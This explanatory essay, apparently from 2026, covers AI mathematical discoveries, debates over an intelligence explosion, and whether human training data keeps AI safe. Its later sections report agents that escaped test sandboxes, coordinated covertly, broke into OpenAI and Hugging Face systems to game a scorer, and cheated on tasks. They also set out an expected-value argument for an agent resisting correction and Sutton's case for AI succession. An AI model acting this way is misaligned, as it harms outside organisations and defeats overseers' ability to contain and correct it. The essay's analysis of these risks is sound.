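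More claims followed in late November. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed two in a blog post that *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* summarises. OpenAI said it had determined exactly how fast very large matrices can be multiplied, a question nearly six decades old. OpenAI and Anthropic also separately presented proofs on VP versus VNP, an algebraic analogue of the question of whether finding solutions is harder than checking them.

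### Whether these results are recombination

All the ingredients of the unit distance proof had already been published. Number theorists had known for decades about the towers of number fields it uses, and other researchers had used them to construct codes and pack spheres. Alon and colleagues say the new step was to let the number fields grow without limit. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the Riemann proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first impression was that it relies on much of the Langlands program, a broad set of links between number theory and the study of symmetry.

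Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs something new, either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. By Alpöge's account, the proof makes at least a new connection, because it uses theta lifts where Stepanov used derivatives. It won't be clear whether the proof also contains a new type of mathematics until mathematicians have had time to understand it. In Boden's terms, the unit distance proof is combinational and exploratory, and the Riemann proof might also be transformational.

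Aaronson titled his post on the proof "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". Anyone who still believes that language models are stochastic parrots, stitching language together without reference to meaning, has to explain how they can prove theorems. Sceptics have explained this in several ways, crediting something other than the model's originality.

One is the verifier, Lean. If each line of a 17-million-line proof had a 99.99% chance of being valid, the chance that all of them were valid would be about one in $10^{754}$. A model that wrote the code without checking it would almost certainly fail, so Lean must have been essential for getting the details right. But Lean only checks whether each step is valid. It would accept endless true theorems that don't lead towards the Riemann Hypothesis, so something else had to choose which theorems to prove.

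For the Riemann proof, part of that choice came from an expert, Alpöge. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a fast horse. The comparison seems fair, since Alpöge chose the approach and worked on it for weeks. Claude did not produce the proof alone, and a beginner with the same model might not have managed it.

Neither explanation accounts for the unit distance result. The model received no expert guidance on that problem, and OpenAI does not mention a proof checker. In its written reasoning, the model tried ideas from many areas of mathematics and dropped most of them quickly. The number theorist Arul Shankar says that once it reached the crucial idea, it worked towards the proof methodically. So the model varied, evaluated and retained ideas within its own reasoning, a combination that Sutton says a purely generative model lacks.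 OpenAI's model was probably not purely generative in his sense, because developers normally train reasoning models with reinforcement learning.

A third explanation is that the model simply searched more patiently than people do. Few people would have met the four conditions that Thomas Bloom lists for a human discoverer in the reflections Alon and colleagues published with the proof. A good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalise his construction to other number fields, and know enough about towers of fields.

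Mathematicians who came close also had mathematical reasons to be discouraged. Will Sawin explains that replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed number field of the right kind gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to find a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

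Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, suggests a way to measure how much originality a proof needs. Imagine giving an expert hints until the expert can finish the proof. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k+t$$

because someone without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. Ten bits of hints mean 1,024 possibilities, which a patient searcher can work through, but 60 bits mean more than $10^{18}$. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to use ever larger number fields while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks these are fairly short, even allowing for how surprising the first one was. He guesses that the 2010 breakthrough by Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a related problem of Erdős would have needed a much longer list.

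On this view, AI systems have an advantage when a proof needs a few unlikely choices and wide knowledge. The measure is informal, and Gowers calls his estimates wild speculation. He also expected AI to solve problems soon that people could not dismiss as easier than they had looked. Half a year later, the Riemann Hypothesis is the best candidate, because generations of leading mathematicians had thought about it. But experts supplied some of the hints, and nobody can yet say how many.

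Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine mathematicians could have found the counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking, but that they had no particular reason to look. She also warns that the published success does not reflect all the times AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. Both points are reasons not to treat the model as a superhuman mathematician, but the result was still unknown beforehand.

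The strongest remaining criticism is about what people gain from such results. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, objects that mathematics is about asking why and that the Riemann code does not answer that question, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Shing-Tung Yau told reporters that machines are much better at solving problems than at posing important ones, as HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界* reports. People posed every famous problem described here, so these results are not evidence against his view. There are early signs that models can contribute ideas as well as answers. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) credits its decisive new idea entirely to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro.

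All these results were implied by the record, because they follow from axioms and definitions that mathematicians already accepted. The broad conclusion that AI cannot discover what people do not know is now false for knowledge of this kind. The unit distance proof may recombine published ideas, but it is still a discovery, because before May 2026 nobody knew that the conjecture was false and most experts believed it was true.

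The model's reasoning about unit distances also counts against the premise that a model can judge ideas only by how often people have said similar things. Felin and Holweg expected a model trained on the texts available in 1633 to side with the majority against Galileo. The literature on unit distances strongly favoured Erdős's conjecture, yet most of the model's reasoning went into trying to disprove it.

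The argument could still hold for a model that has only been pretrained. These results don't test that case, because the systems had further training and, in some cases, proof checkers and expert help. The argument also still applies to knowledge that requires new observation. Physicists can use the same models to derive a theory's consequences, but Defector points out that an experiment still has to decide between theories that are equally consistent.

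## Whether human data would stop AI from outgrowing its makers

The fact that AI systems learn from human data does not show that they can't outgrow the people who made them. Even someone who accepts that these systems have proved new theorems might think it does, reasoning that everything a model knows came from people, so it knows nothing that people don't, so it can't surpass them. The mathematical results of 2026, such as the Riemann proof, count against the claim that a model knows nothing people don't. Even if that claim were true, it wouldn't follow that a model can't surpass people, because what people or organisations can do depends on more than which facts they know.

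### If models knew only what people know

AI models could surpass their makers even if everything they knew was already known to someone. One model could hold the knowledge of thousands of specialists and read far faster than any of them. Once a company had trained the model, it could run as many copies as its computers allowed, whereas every new surgeon needs years of training. Organisations already surpass their members in a similar way. A shipyard builds ships that none of its workers could build alone, even if they know only what workers at other yards know.

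The limit would also be hard to maintain. To stay within it, a model with the combined knowledge of a dermatologist and a cardiologist would have to fail to identify the illness that fits a patient's skin and heart symptoms.

Anthropic's search for new enzymes used about 950 agents for 21 hours, or some 20,000 agent-hours. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to put in that much time. A company that kept 30,000 agents running around the clock would get

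$$30{,}000\times24\times365\approx 263\text{ million agent-hours a year}$$

or about 131,000 working years. That would equal the work of 131,000 experts only if an agent's hour achieved as much as an expert's, which nobody has shown. If it achieved a tenth as much, the total would still be 13,000 working years, but extra hours don't make up for every weakness. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their most ambitious ideas early, with plenty of budget left.

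Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If $n$ copies each estimate a quantity, their errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $c$, then the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.25, no number of copies voting on one answer can do better than four independent experts. The correlation matters less when the copies divide up a task.

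According to i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that, in virtually every field, surpasses what tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could achieve in a decade of work on one problem. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 working years in a decade. The 30,000 agents would put in as many hours in about 18 months, so hours are not the main obstacle. The agents would also have to do good work and coordinate it. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that human-level AI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model.

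### Four routes past human level

Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, describes four routes from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence. Two summaries, Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență* and *Что будет после AGI* (2026), set out the obstacles on each:

| Route | What would improve | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
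| Scaling | Size of models, amount of data, computation per answer | Too little good data, diminishing returns, limited infrastructure |
| New paradigms | Basic methods of learning and reasoning | No agreement on whether current designs can overcome their weaknesses |
| Coordination | Teamwork among many agents | Coordination costs, spreading errors, collusion |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI's own code, training methods and chips | Unreliable evaluation can stall progress |

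A shortage of human text directly threatens only the scaling route. The essay does not settle whether AI systems will invent new concepts or only recombine existing information. That question matters most for the route through new paradigms.

*Что будет после AGI* also gives the essay's growth figures. Computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and training algorithms have become three to six times as efficient each year. Together, these gains make the same result 4.5 to 9 times cheaper each year. Even a fourfold annual improvement would cut the cost of a task from $1 billion to about $1,000 in ten years, since $4^{10}$ is about a million. Combined with growing investment, these gains could increase the number of available agents more than a thousandfold by 2030. Mediafax stresses that these are extrapolations, and that more and faster agents would not guarantee superintelligence.

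The extrapolation may also depend on data more than it seems to. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms probably came from better training data, and that source of improvement could run out.

### Whether scarce data would slow AI that improves AI

In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve the software behind AI, the improved systems do the same work faster, and the process repeats without needing more chips. Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) examines whether a lack of data would prevent this. Davidson isn't worried about the amount of data, because better software gets the same results from less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. He takes two other problems more seriously.

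Developers now improve the quality of training data by drawing on human expertise. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once an AI system outperforms the best experts, people can't supply examples better than its own work. The system would have to make better ones itself, either by thinking for a long time about a problem and training on the result, or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve.

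The other problem is what Davidson calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind most language models, from a vast number of blog posts, tutorials and programs. If an AI system invents something equally important, the next model will have only a few documents about it. A good human researcher could learn from those, but current models need many more examples. AI might therefore fall behind people at using the techniques it invented, even if it matches them at using the ones it learned from human data. It could write the missing examples itself, though that would take resources.

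Davidson expects both problems to slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. For example, if three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Each still takes half as long as the one before. He would be surprised if the problems more than doubled the total time.

This depends on the handicap staying about the same. If it doubled with each improvement, the three steps would take 12, 12 and 12 months, and progress would not accelerate. The handicap could grow this way if work became harder to check as it moved further beyond what people understand. Davidson expects otherwise, arguing that better learning methods would incur the paradigm tax once, after which models could master new ideas from few examples.

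He is less confident about the stage before an explosion. There is plenty of data on programming but much less that demonstrates good research judgement, and skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer poorly. A lack of data could therefore significantly delay the automation of AI research.

### Whether practice in a data centre is enough

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that AI could become superintelligent in most fields while shut inside a data centre. He argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that the data they would need for most jobs does not exist. The internet contains the code that programmers wrote, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner would not help, because it would still lack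 the data.

Reed thinks simulations would not solve this because the system could not tell whether practice in them was making it better at the real task. He notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on one well-known test. Some information, such as whether customers will buy a new product, doesn't exist until people act. He concludes that superintelligence is possible but would require slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy.

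Davidson answers that a learning method can transfer even when a trained network does not, as AlphaZero's did from chess to Go. A system could develop an efficient learning method on digital tasks, then apply it to recordings of real work. Recordings from 1,000 people in one occupation over four months would provide more than 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such data, but he expects many to accept deals that reserve the resulting AI for their own use. In competitive industries, he thinks AI could learn most work within a year of the explosion.

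Reed has the better case when results take a long time to appear. Anthropic concedes in the June 2026 paper described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that even a self-improving AI could not quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use. Reed's argument is weaker for AI research, because a company can train a model and measure it directly. But he says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI would need more data to master that research in the first place. Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way" to overcome a shortage of data.

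Sutton and Yann LeCun see language models as large stores of what people have written, and expect their abilities to level off. Sutton wants systems that keep learning from their own actions, while LeCun wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves, for example from video. If they are right, the limit applies to language models, and AI built another way could still surpass human level.

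### Computation as a separate limit

An AI system with all the data it wanted would still need computers to run experiments. Let $L$ be the amount of research work and $K$ the computation available for experiments, both set to 1 today. Economists often describe inputs that can't fully replace each other with a formula such as

$$\text{pace}=\left(\tfrac12L^{\rho}+\tfrac12K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

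where a more negative $\rho$ means that extra work does less to make up for scarce computation. If $\rho=-0.2$ and $K$ stays fixed, a thousand times as much research work makes progress about ten times as fast, and unlimited work makes it 32 times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar ceiling of about 30. If $\rho=-1$, the ceiling is only 2. The dispute over computation is therefore largely about the value of $\rho$.

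A related calculation concerns whether progress would keep accelerating. Suppose the growth rate of software efficiency $A$ is proportional to $L^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$, where $L$ is research effort and $\beta$ reflects how much harder improvements get to find. If AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, $L$ rises in proportion to $A$, so the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. It increases only if $r=\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that accounting for the computation used in experiments cuts $r$ to about a third, which puts it below 1. The paper's proposed experiments include randomly assigning computing budgets and separating the contribution of data from that of algorithms.

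Davidson similarly concedes that some algorithms, including the transformer, help only in large training runs. If progress would be half as fast with training computation held constant, $r$ would be half as large, and he says this "could very plausibly block" an explosion. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026), by Davidson and James Tillman, discusses what this means for automated researchers who can run only small experiments. More human data would not remove the need for large training runs.

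### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Until recently, the main public evidence was AI companies' own figures. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems. But writing code is only part of research, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation inside the company that drew on results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval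 of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period.

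Employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but the two figures don't necessarily conflict. If AI does half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole takes

$$\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac1{12}\approx0.54$$

of the original time, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast.

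Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and AI research automation is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks it already has in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The evidence that AI has caused some acceleration is good, but it does not establish that AI alone has caused a sustained doubling. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, AI on its own raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. The faster period has also lasted only a year.

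Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation.

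Some sceptics attribute the acceleration to computation instead. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee, cites the observation that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. That does not rule out computation as a cause, because most research computation goes to producing data and running internal experiments rather than to final training runs, according to Transformer.

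People still direct the work. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. How soon that changes depends largely on research judgement, which a benchmark of well-specified tasks hardly measures.

METR saw no sign that data, algorithms or computation would seriously hold back progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. The finding is some evidence against an imminent data shortage in AI research, but it does not test Reed's claim about work outside the data centre.

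## Whether human data would stop AI from turning against its makers

People who expect human data to keep AI safe may be thinking of an AI system's abilities or of its goals. Some think a system that knows only what people know would be too weak to do serious harm. Others think a system trained on human writing will have roughly the same goals as people. These are separate questions, because even a very capable system is no danger to its makers if it reliably does what they intend, and a much weaker one can harm them if it doesn't.

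A model's motive here means its tendency to choose some actions over others, which doesn't require feelings. Researchers call a system *aligned* if it tends to act as its developers and users intend, and *misaligned* if it doesn't. A misaligned system may harm people without any hostility, just because doing so helps it finish a task.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models were supposed to work without access to the internet or to each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July,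 and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

OpenAI also let three outside investigators spend six days on its premises. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

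OpenAI restricted the investigation mostly to one week of activity and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free AI model use.

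The agents' aim was mundane. Many of them had been stuck on test problems that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for another way to get credit. They soon worked out the expected answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores. METR concludes that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) reports that an author of Hugging Face's own technical review also thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the findings that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

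TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* describes three other incidents that came to light the same year, in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. In some of the year's incidents, models exploited flaws to escape. In others, configuration errors left a connection open although the developers had told the models they were in a simulation. A model that attacks a real company while believing the company is simulated has not clearly shown a bad motive, so the cases involving configuration errors are mainly evidence about ability and poor containment.

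*How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) reports that agents also entered Australia's Medicare statistics service and altered a third party's database. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* attributes an intrusion into an Australian healthcare database to an OpenAI agent doing research. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but gives no source for that number.

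### Whether limited knowledge makes a system harmless

These incidents are strong evidence that models built on human data can do real harm. They are weaker evidence about a system that knows only what people know, because OpenAI's agents found several software flaws that nobody had reported. But those flaws could be deduced from code that people had written, and human security researchers routinely find such flaws. Other parts of the attack needed no discovery, such as using Hugging Face login details that were already exposed on the public internet.

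People commit fraud, theft and sabotage with ordinary knowledge, and a system limited to that knowledge could do the same with more patience and in many copies. Defenders would have the same knowledge but a harder job, because they have to close every weak point while an attacker needs only one. If a company has 300 weak points and closes each with 99% reliability, the chance that at least one stays open is

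$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$$

An agent that keeps trying may well find it. Agents can also achieve more together than alone. METR found that some agents risked their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group.

Limited knowledge might still prevent some disasters, such as an attack with a weapon nobody knows how to build. The damage in July was also modest, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. So someone could accept that these systems can break into companies and still doubt that they could threaten humanity. But people already know how to make nuclear weapons, so limiting AI to human knowledge offers little reassurance.

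### Norms in human text

The second claim, that human data produces human aims, is more plausible. Pretraining teaches a model how people behave as well as what they know. People writing to a grieving friend usually offer sympathy, so a model that predicts such letters well will write sympathetic ones too.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks pretrained models learn in an unusual way because they imitate automatically. A person can watch a queue without joining it, and imitates others only when something makes imitation attractive. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes therefore accepts a chatbot's kindness as real but limited evidence that it isn't secretly indifferent to people, since it inherited most of its behaviour from people, most of whom aren't indifferent to others.

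The July records give some support for this. A few agents found the message board, saw what the others were doing and left. One of them called it "clearly unethical". A different agent stopped because its instructions did not cover an attack on Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. OpenAI takes the refusals as a sign that some ethical limits stayed active, but they did not stay active in enough agents to prevent the attack.

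Human text is also full of people who lie, steal and seize power. A model could share human aims without sharing its developer's, and employees and soldiers have turned on their superiors throughout history. A model that has learned the whole range of human behaviour can reproduce any part of it, depending on the context. If it acted like a dishonest person in one conversation in 10,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 dishonest ones daily.

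The context also matters because developers usually tell a model that it is an AI, so the text most relevant to its next action may be text about AI. That text includes stories about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. A model that predicts what an AI would do could behave like the AIs described there. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

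### Models trained with and without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained the first on the unfiltered text. For the second, they used word lists to remove documents about AI or hostile non-human minds, roughly 9% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they kept the full text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces an important decision. The AI chooses the harmful option in the documents for one model and the responsible option in those for the other. The documents imitated news reports, research papers, film plots and other kinds of writing.

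The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. Most of the situations came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered these but not the rest, which came from textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
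|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Responsible AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random between the two options would make the misaligned choice half the time. The unchanged model was not far from that rate, and adding stories of harmful AI brought it to about half. The added stories had no effect on the textbook questions. These results are weak evidence that such stories make models more likely to turn against people. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed neutral and favourable text as well as frightening text.

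The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions the examples did not cover. Tice and colleagues point out that these examples often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered text contained hardly any such choices. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the examples only in the last tenth of training. The method lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

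The effect also survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unchanged model still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about responsible AI. Even the model that had read about harmful AI did better than the unchanged one, possibly because post-training can suppress bad behaviour more easily if the model has a clear idea of what bad behaviour is.

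So human text shapes what a model tends to do, and developers can improve the result by choosing the text. But the test measured which of two written options a model chose, and a model that chooses the right one may act differently when it has tools and a difficult task. These models were too weak to be tested that way. The researchers also trained each version only once and left out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the stage at which a model can learn that cheating is rewarded.

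### When cheating earns the reward

*Reward hacking* means getting a reward without doing the task as intended. In an early example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. A verifier that checks only the result can't distinguish this kind of cheating from a solution that does the task as intended.

Impossible tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a task that has no honest solution. Fifteen attempts fail, and one passes by cheating. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the GRPO formula gives the cheating attempt an advantage of

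$$\frac{1-0.0625}{0.242}\approx 3.9$$

and each honest attempt an advantage of about −0.26. For comparison, an honest success on a problem that the model solves half the time has an advantage of only 1. A few broken tasks in a training set can therefore be effective lessons in cheating.

A model rewarded for cheating may learn more than the particular trick, because training makes everything in a rewarded attempt more likely, including the reasoning. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software package and instead found a way to copy the original. Its reasoning included the question of whether this was allowed and the conclusion "We just need solve. Fine." The attempt received a high reward. Rewarding many attempts like that could teach a model to disregard rules in general.

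Something of this kind may have happened before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, probed the limits of their tools and sent each other unauthorised messages. OpenAI thinks the rewards for such behaviour may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the July tests. It does not describe a comparison with a model trained without those rewards, so the evidence that they were a cause is suggestive at best.

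Controlled experiments have found that a well-behaved model can become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of unsafe examples, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Tice and colleagues cite work showing that this can also happen in realistic post-training. They also found that their examples of responsible AI did not protect a model against it. Good habits from pretraining can therefore be fragile, even when developers have deliberately strengthened them.

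The setting also made a large difference in July. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task and stopping.

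### Whether agents that learn from experience can be corrected

Today's models still begin with human text. If their decent behaviour comes largely from imitating people, a system that learned mostly in other ways might behave much less decently. AlphaZero is an extreme case, since it learned without any human games and has no human values. It is harmless because it can only choose moves on a board. The same lack of values would be more worrying in an agent that could send email, spend money or run a laboratory. Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience" proposes agents with roughly these abilities.

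Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents would carry additional risks. People would have fewer chances to intervene in plans that run for months, and agents that don't reason in human terms might be harder to understand. But they argue that an agent that keeps learning could notice when its behaviour upsets people and change it, and that people could correct its reward over time. If an agent set out to make as many paperclips as possible, signs of human concern would alter its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games the system. They concede that correcting the reward does not guarantee perfect alignment. They also expect the slowness of physical experiments to slow self-improvement.

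Byrnes agrees that the most powerful future systems will probably learn this way, but thinks the plan for correcting them would fail. In the simplest version of that plan, the reward is a weighted mix of, say, 100 measurements:

$$r = w_1m_1+w_2m_2+\dots+w_{100}m_{100}$$

A network adjusts the weights on the measurements to keep the user satisfied. Byrnes objects that any choice of weights rewards the measurements and not what they stand for. An agent rewarded for the user's daily steps could raise the count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing the user to exercise. Rewarding the user's approval as well doesn't solve this, because an agent could get approval through threats or manipulation. Adjusting the weights doesn't help if all the available rewards are dangerous.

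Byrnes also doubts that the reward would determine what the agent pursues. Such an agent plans with a learned estimate of what is valuable, which can differ from the reward in unfamiliar situations. He points out that many people refuse an addictive drug, although it would be intensely rewarding, because they have learned to value other things. A similar mismatch in an agent would worry a developer who relied on the reward to control it.

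Developers currently deal with both problems by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change something and try again. Byrnes expects this to work well until agents are good enough at planning to treat correction as an obstacle. A made-up example shows why the change could be abrupt. Suppose an agent expects 100 units of what it currently values if it carries on unchanged, 10 if people correct it, and none if it resists and fails. If resistance succeeds with probability $p$, it is worth $100p$, so the agent does better by resisting whenever

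$$100p>10,\quad\text{or}\quad p>10\%$$

An agent with a 1% chance of successfully resisting correction would accept it, while one with the same goals and a 50% chance would not. Developers could watch the weaker agent accept a thousand corrections and still learn little about the stronger one. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example works only if people notice the problem while the agent is still weak enough, or well disposed enough, to let them fix it.

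One way to reduce the danger is to give agents only short-term goals. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a method called MONA, which is meant to prevent long-term strategies that people don't understand. Byrnes thinks it would limit an agent's abilities too much. Silver and Sutton want agents to be free to find strategies that would never occur to a person, as AlphaGo did with its 37th move. That freedom makes discoveries possible, but it also makes an agent's plans harder to check.

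Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that these problems will become serious again because programmers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language. That may be too pessimistic, since the code could have a language model judge an agent's conduct by instructions in plain English. But this would bring human data back into the reward, along with the human judgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid. A capable agent might also learn to fool the language model.

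Byrnes's most alarming claim is that, without new techniques, a seemingly kind agent of this type would almost certainly be only pretending. This goes well beyond his evidence. Nobody has built such an agent, and showing that a reward could be gamed does not establish how often a trained agent would game it. A commenter on his post observed that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that merely produced the feeling of having proved the Riemann Hypothesis. People also learn partly from reward but don't simply chase it, so some way of learning must produce minds like that. Byrnes himself thinks a solution probably exists and hopes to find one by studying human social instincts, but nobody yet knows how the brain produces them.

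In the same discussion, Byrnes tentatively predicted that AI companies would soon fix the dishonesty of their 2025 models without any new ideas. More than a year later, OpenAI reported that its models had cheated in more complex ways as they became more capable. Byrnes, though a severe critic, was therefore too optimistic about today's systems.

### Sutton's case for welcoming more intelligent successors

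Sutton, by contrast, effectively welcomes succession, in which AI gradually takes over from people as the main power in the world. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which he said that organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI stoke it. He predicted that the world will not agree on how to run itself, that people will eventually create true intelligence, that this intelligence will surpass today's human intelligence, and that power will flow to the most intelligent agents. He urged his audience to embrace this future with "courage, pride and a sense of adventure".

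In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. He argues against centralised control based on fear or safety and prefers *decentralised cooperation*, in which agents with different goals work together without a common authority.

Even if all four claims are true, they don't show that people should welcome the result. If power will pass to more intelligent agents, it becomes more important to know what those agents will want. Byrnes compares the situation with the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. Trade with the native peoples would have benefited the Europeans, but taking their land and labour benefited them more. He adds that intelligence and power don't have to lead to this, since working adults could seize their frail parents' property but mostly don't want to.

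AI systems that cooperate with each other don't necessarily cooperate with people either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no common authority, yet they divided the work, shared discoveries and sometimes made sacrifices for the group.

Sutton denies that he favours human extinction, and Byrnes believes him. Byrnes thinks Sutton sees only two options: building superintelligence as fast as possible, even at the risk of extinction, or preventing it forever through a worldwide dictatorship. Someone who saw only those two might choose the first and still regard extinction as a serious loss. Byrnes thinks there are other options, including building such systems only after learning how to make them care about people.
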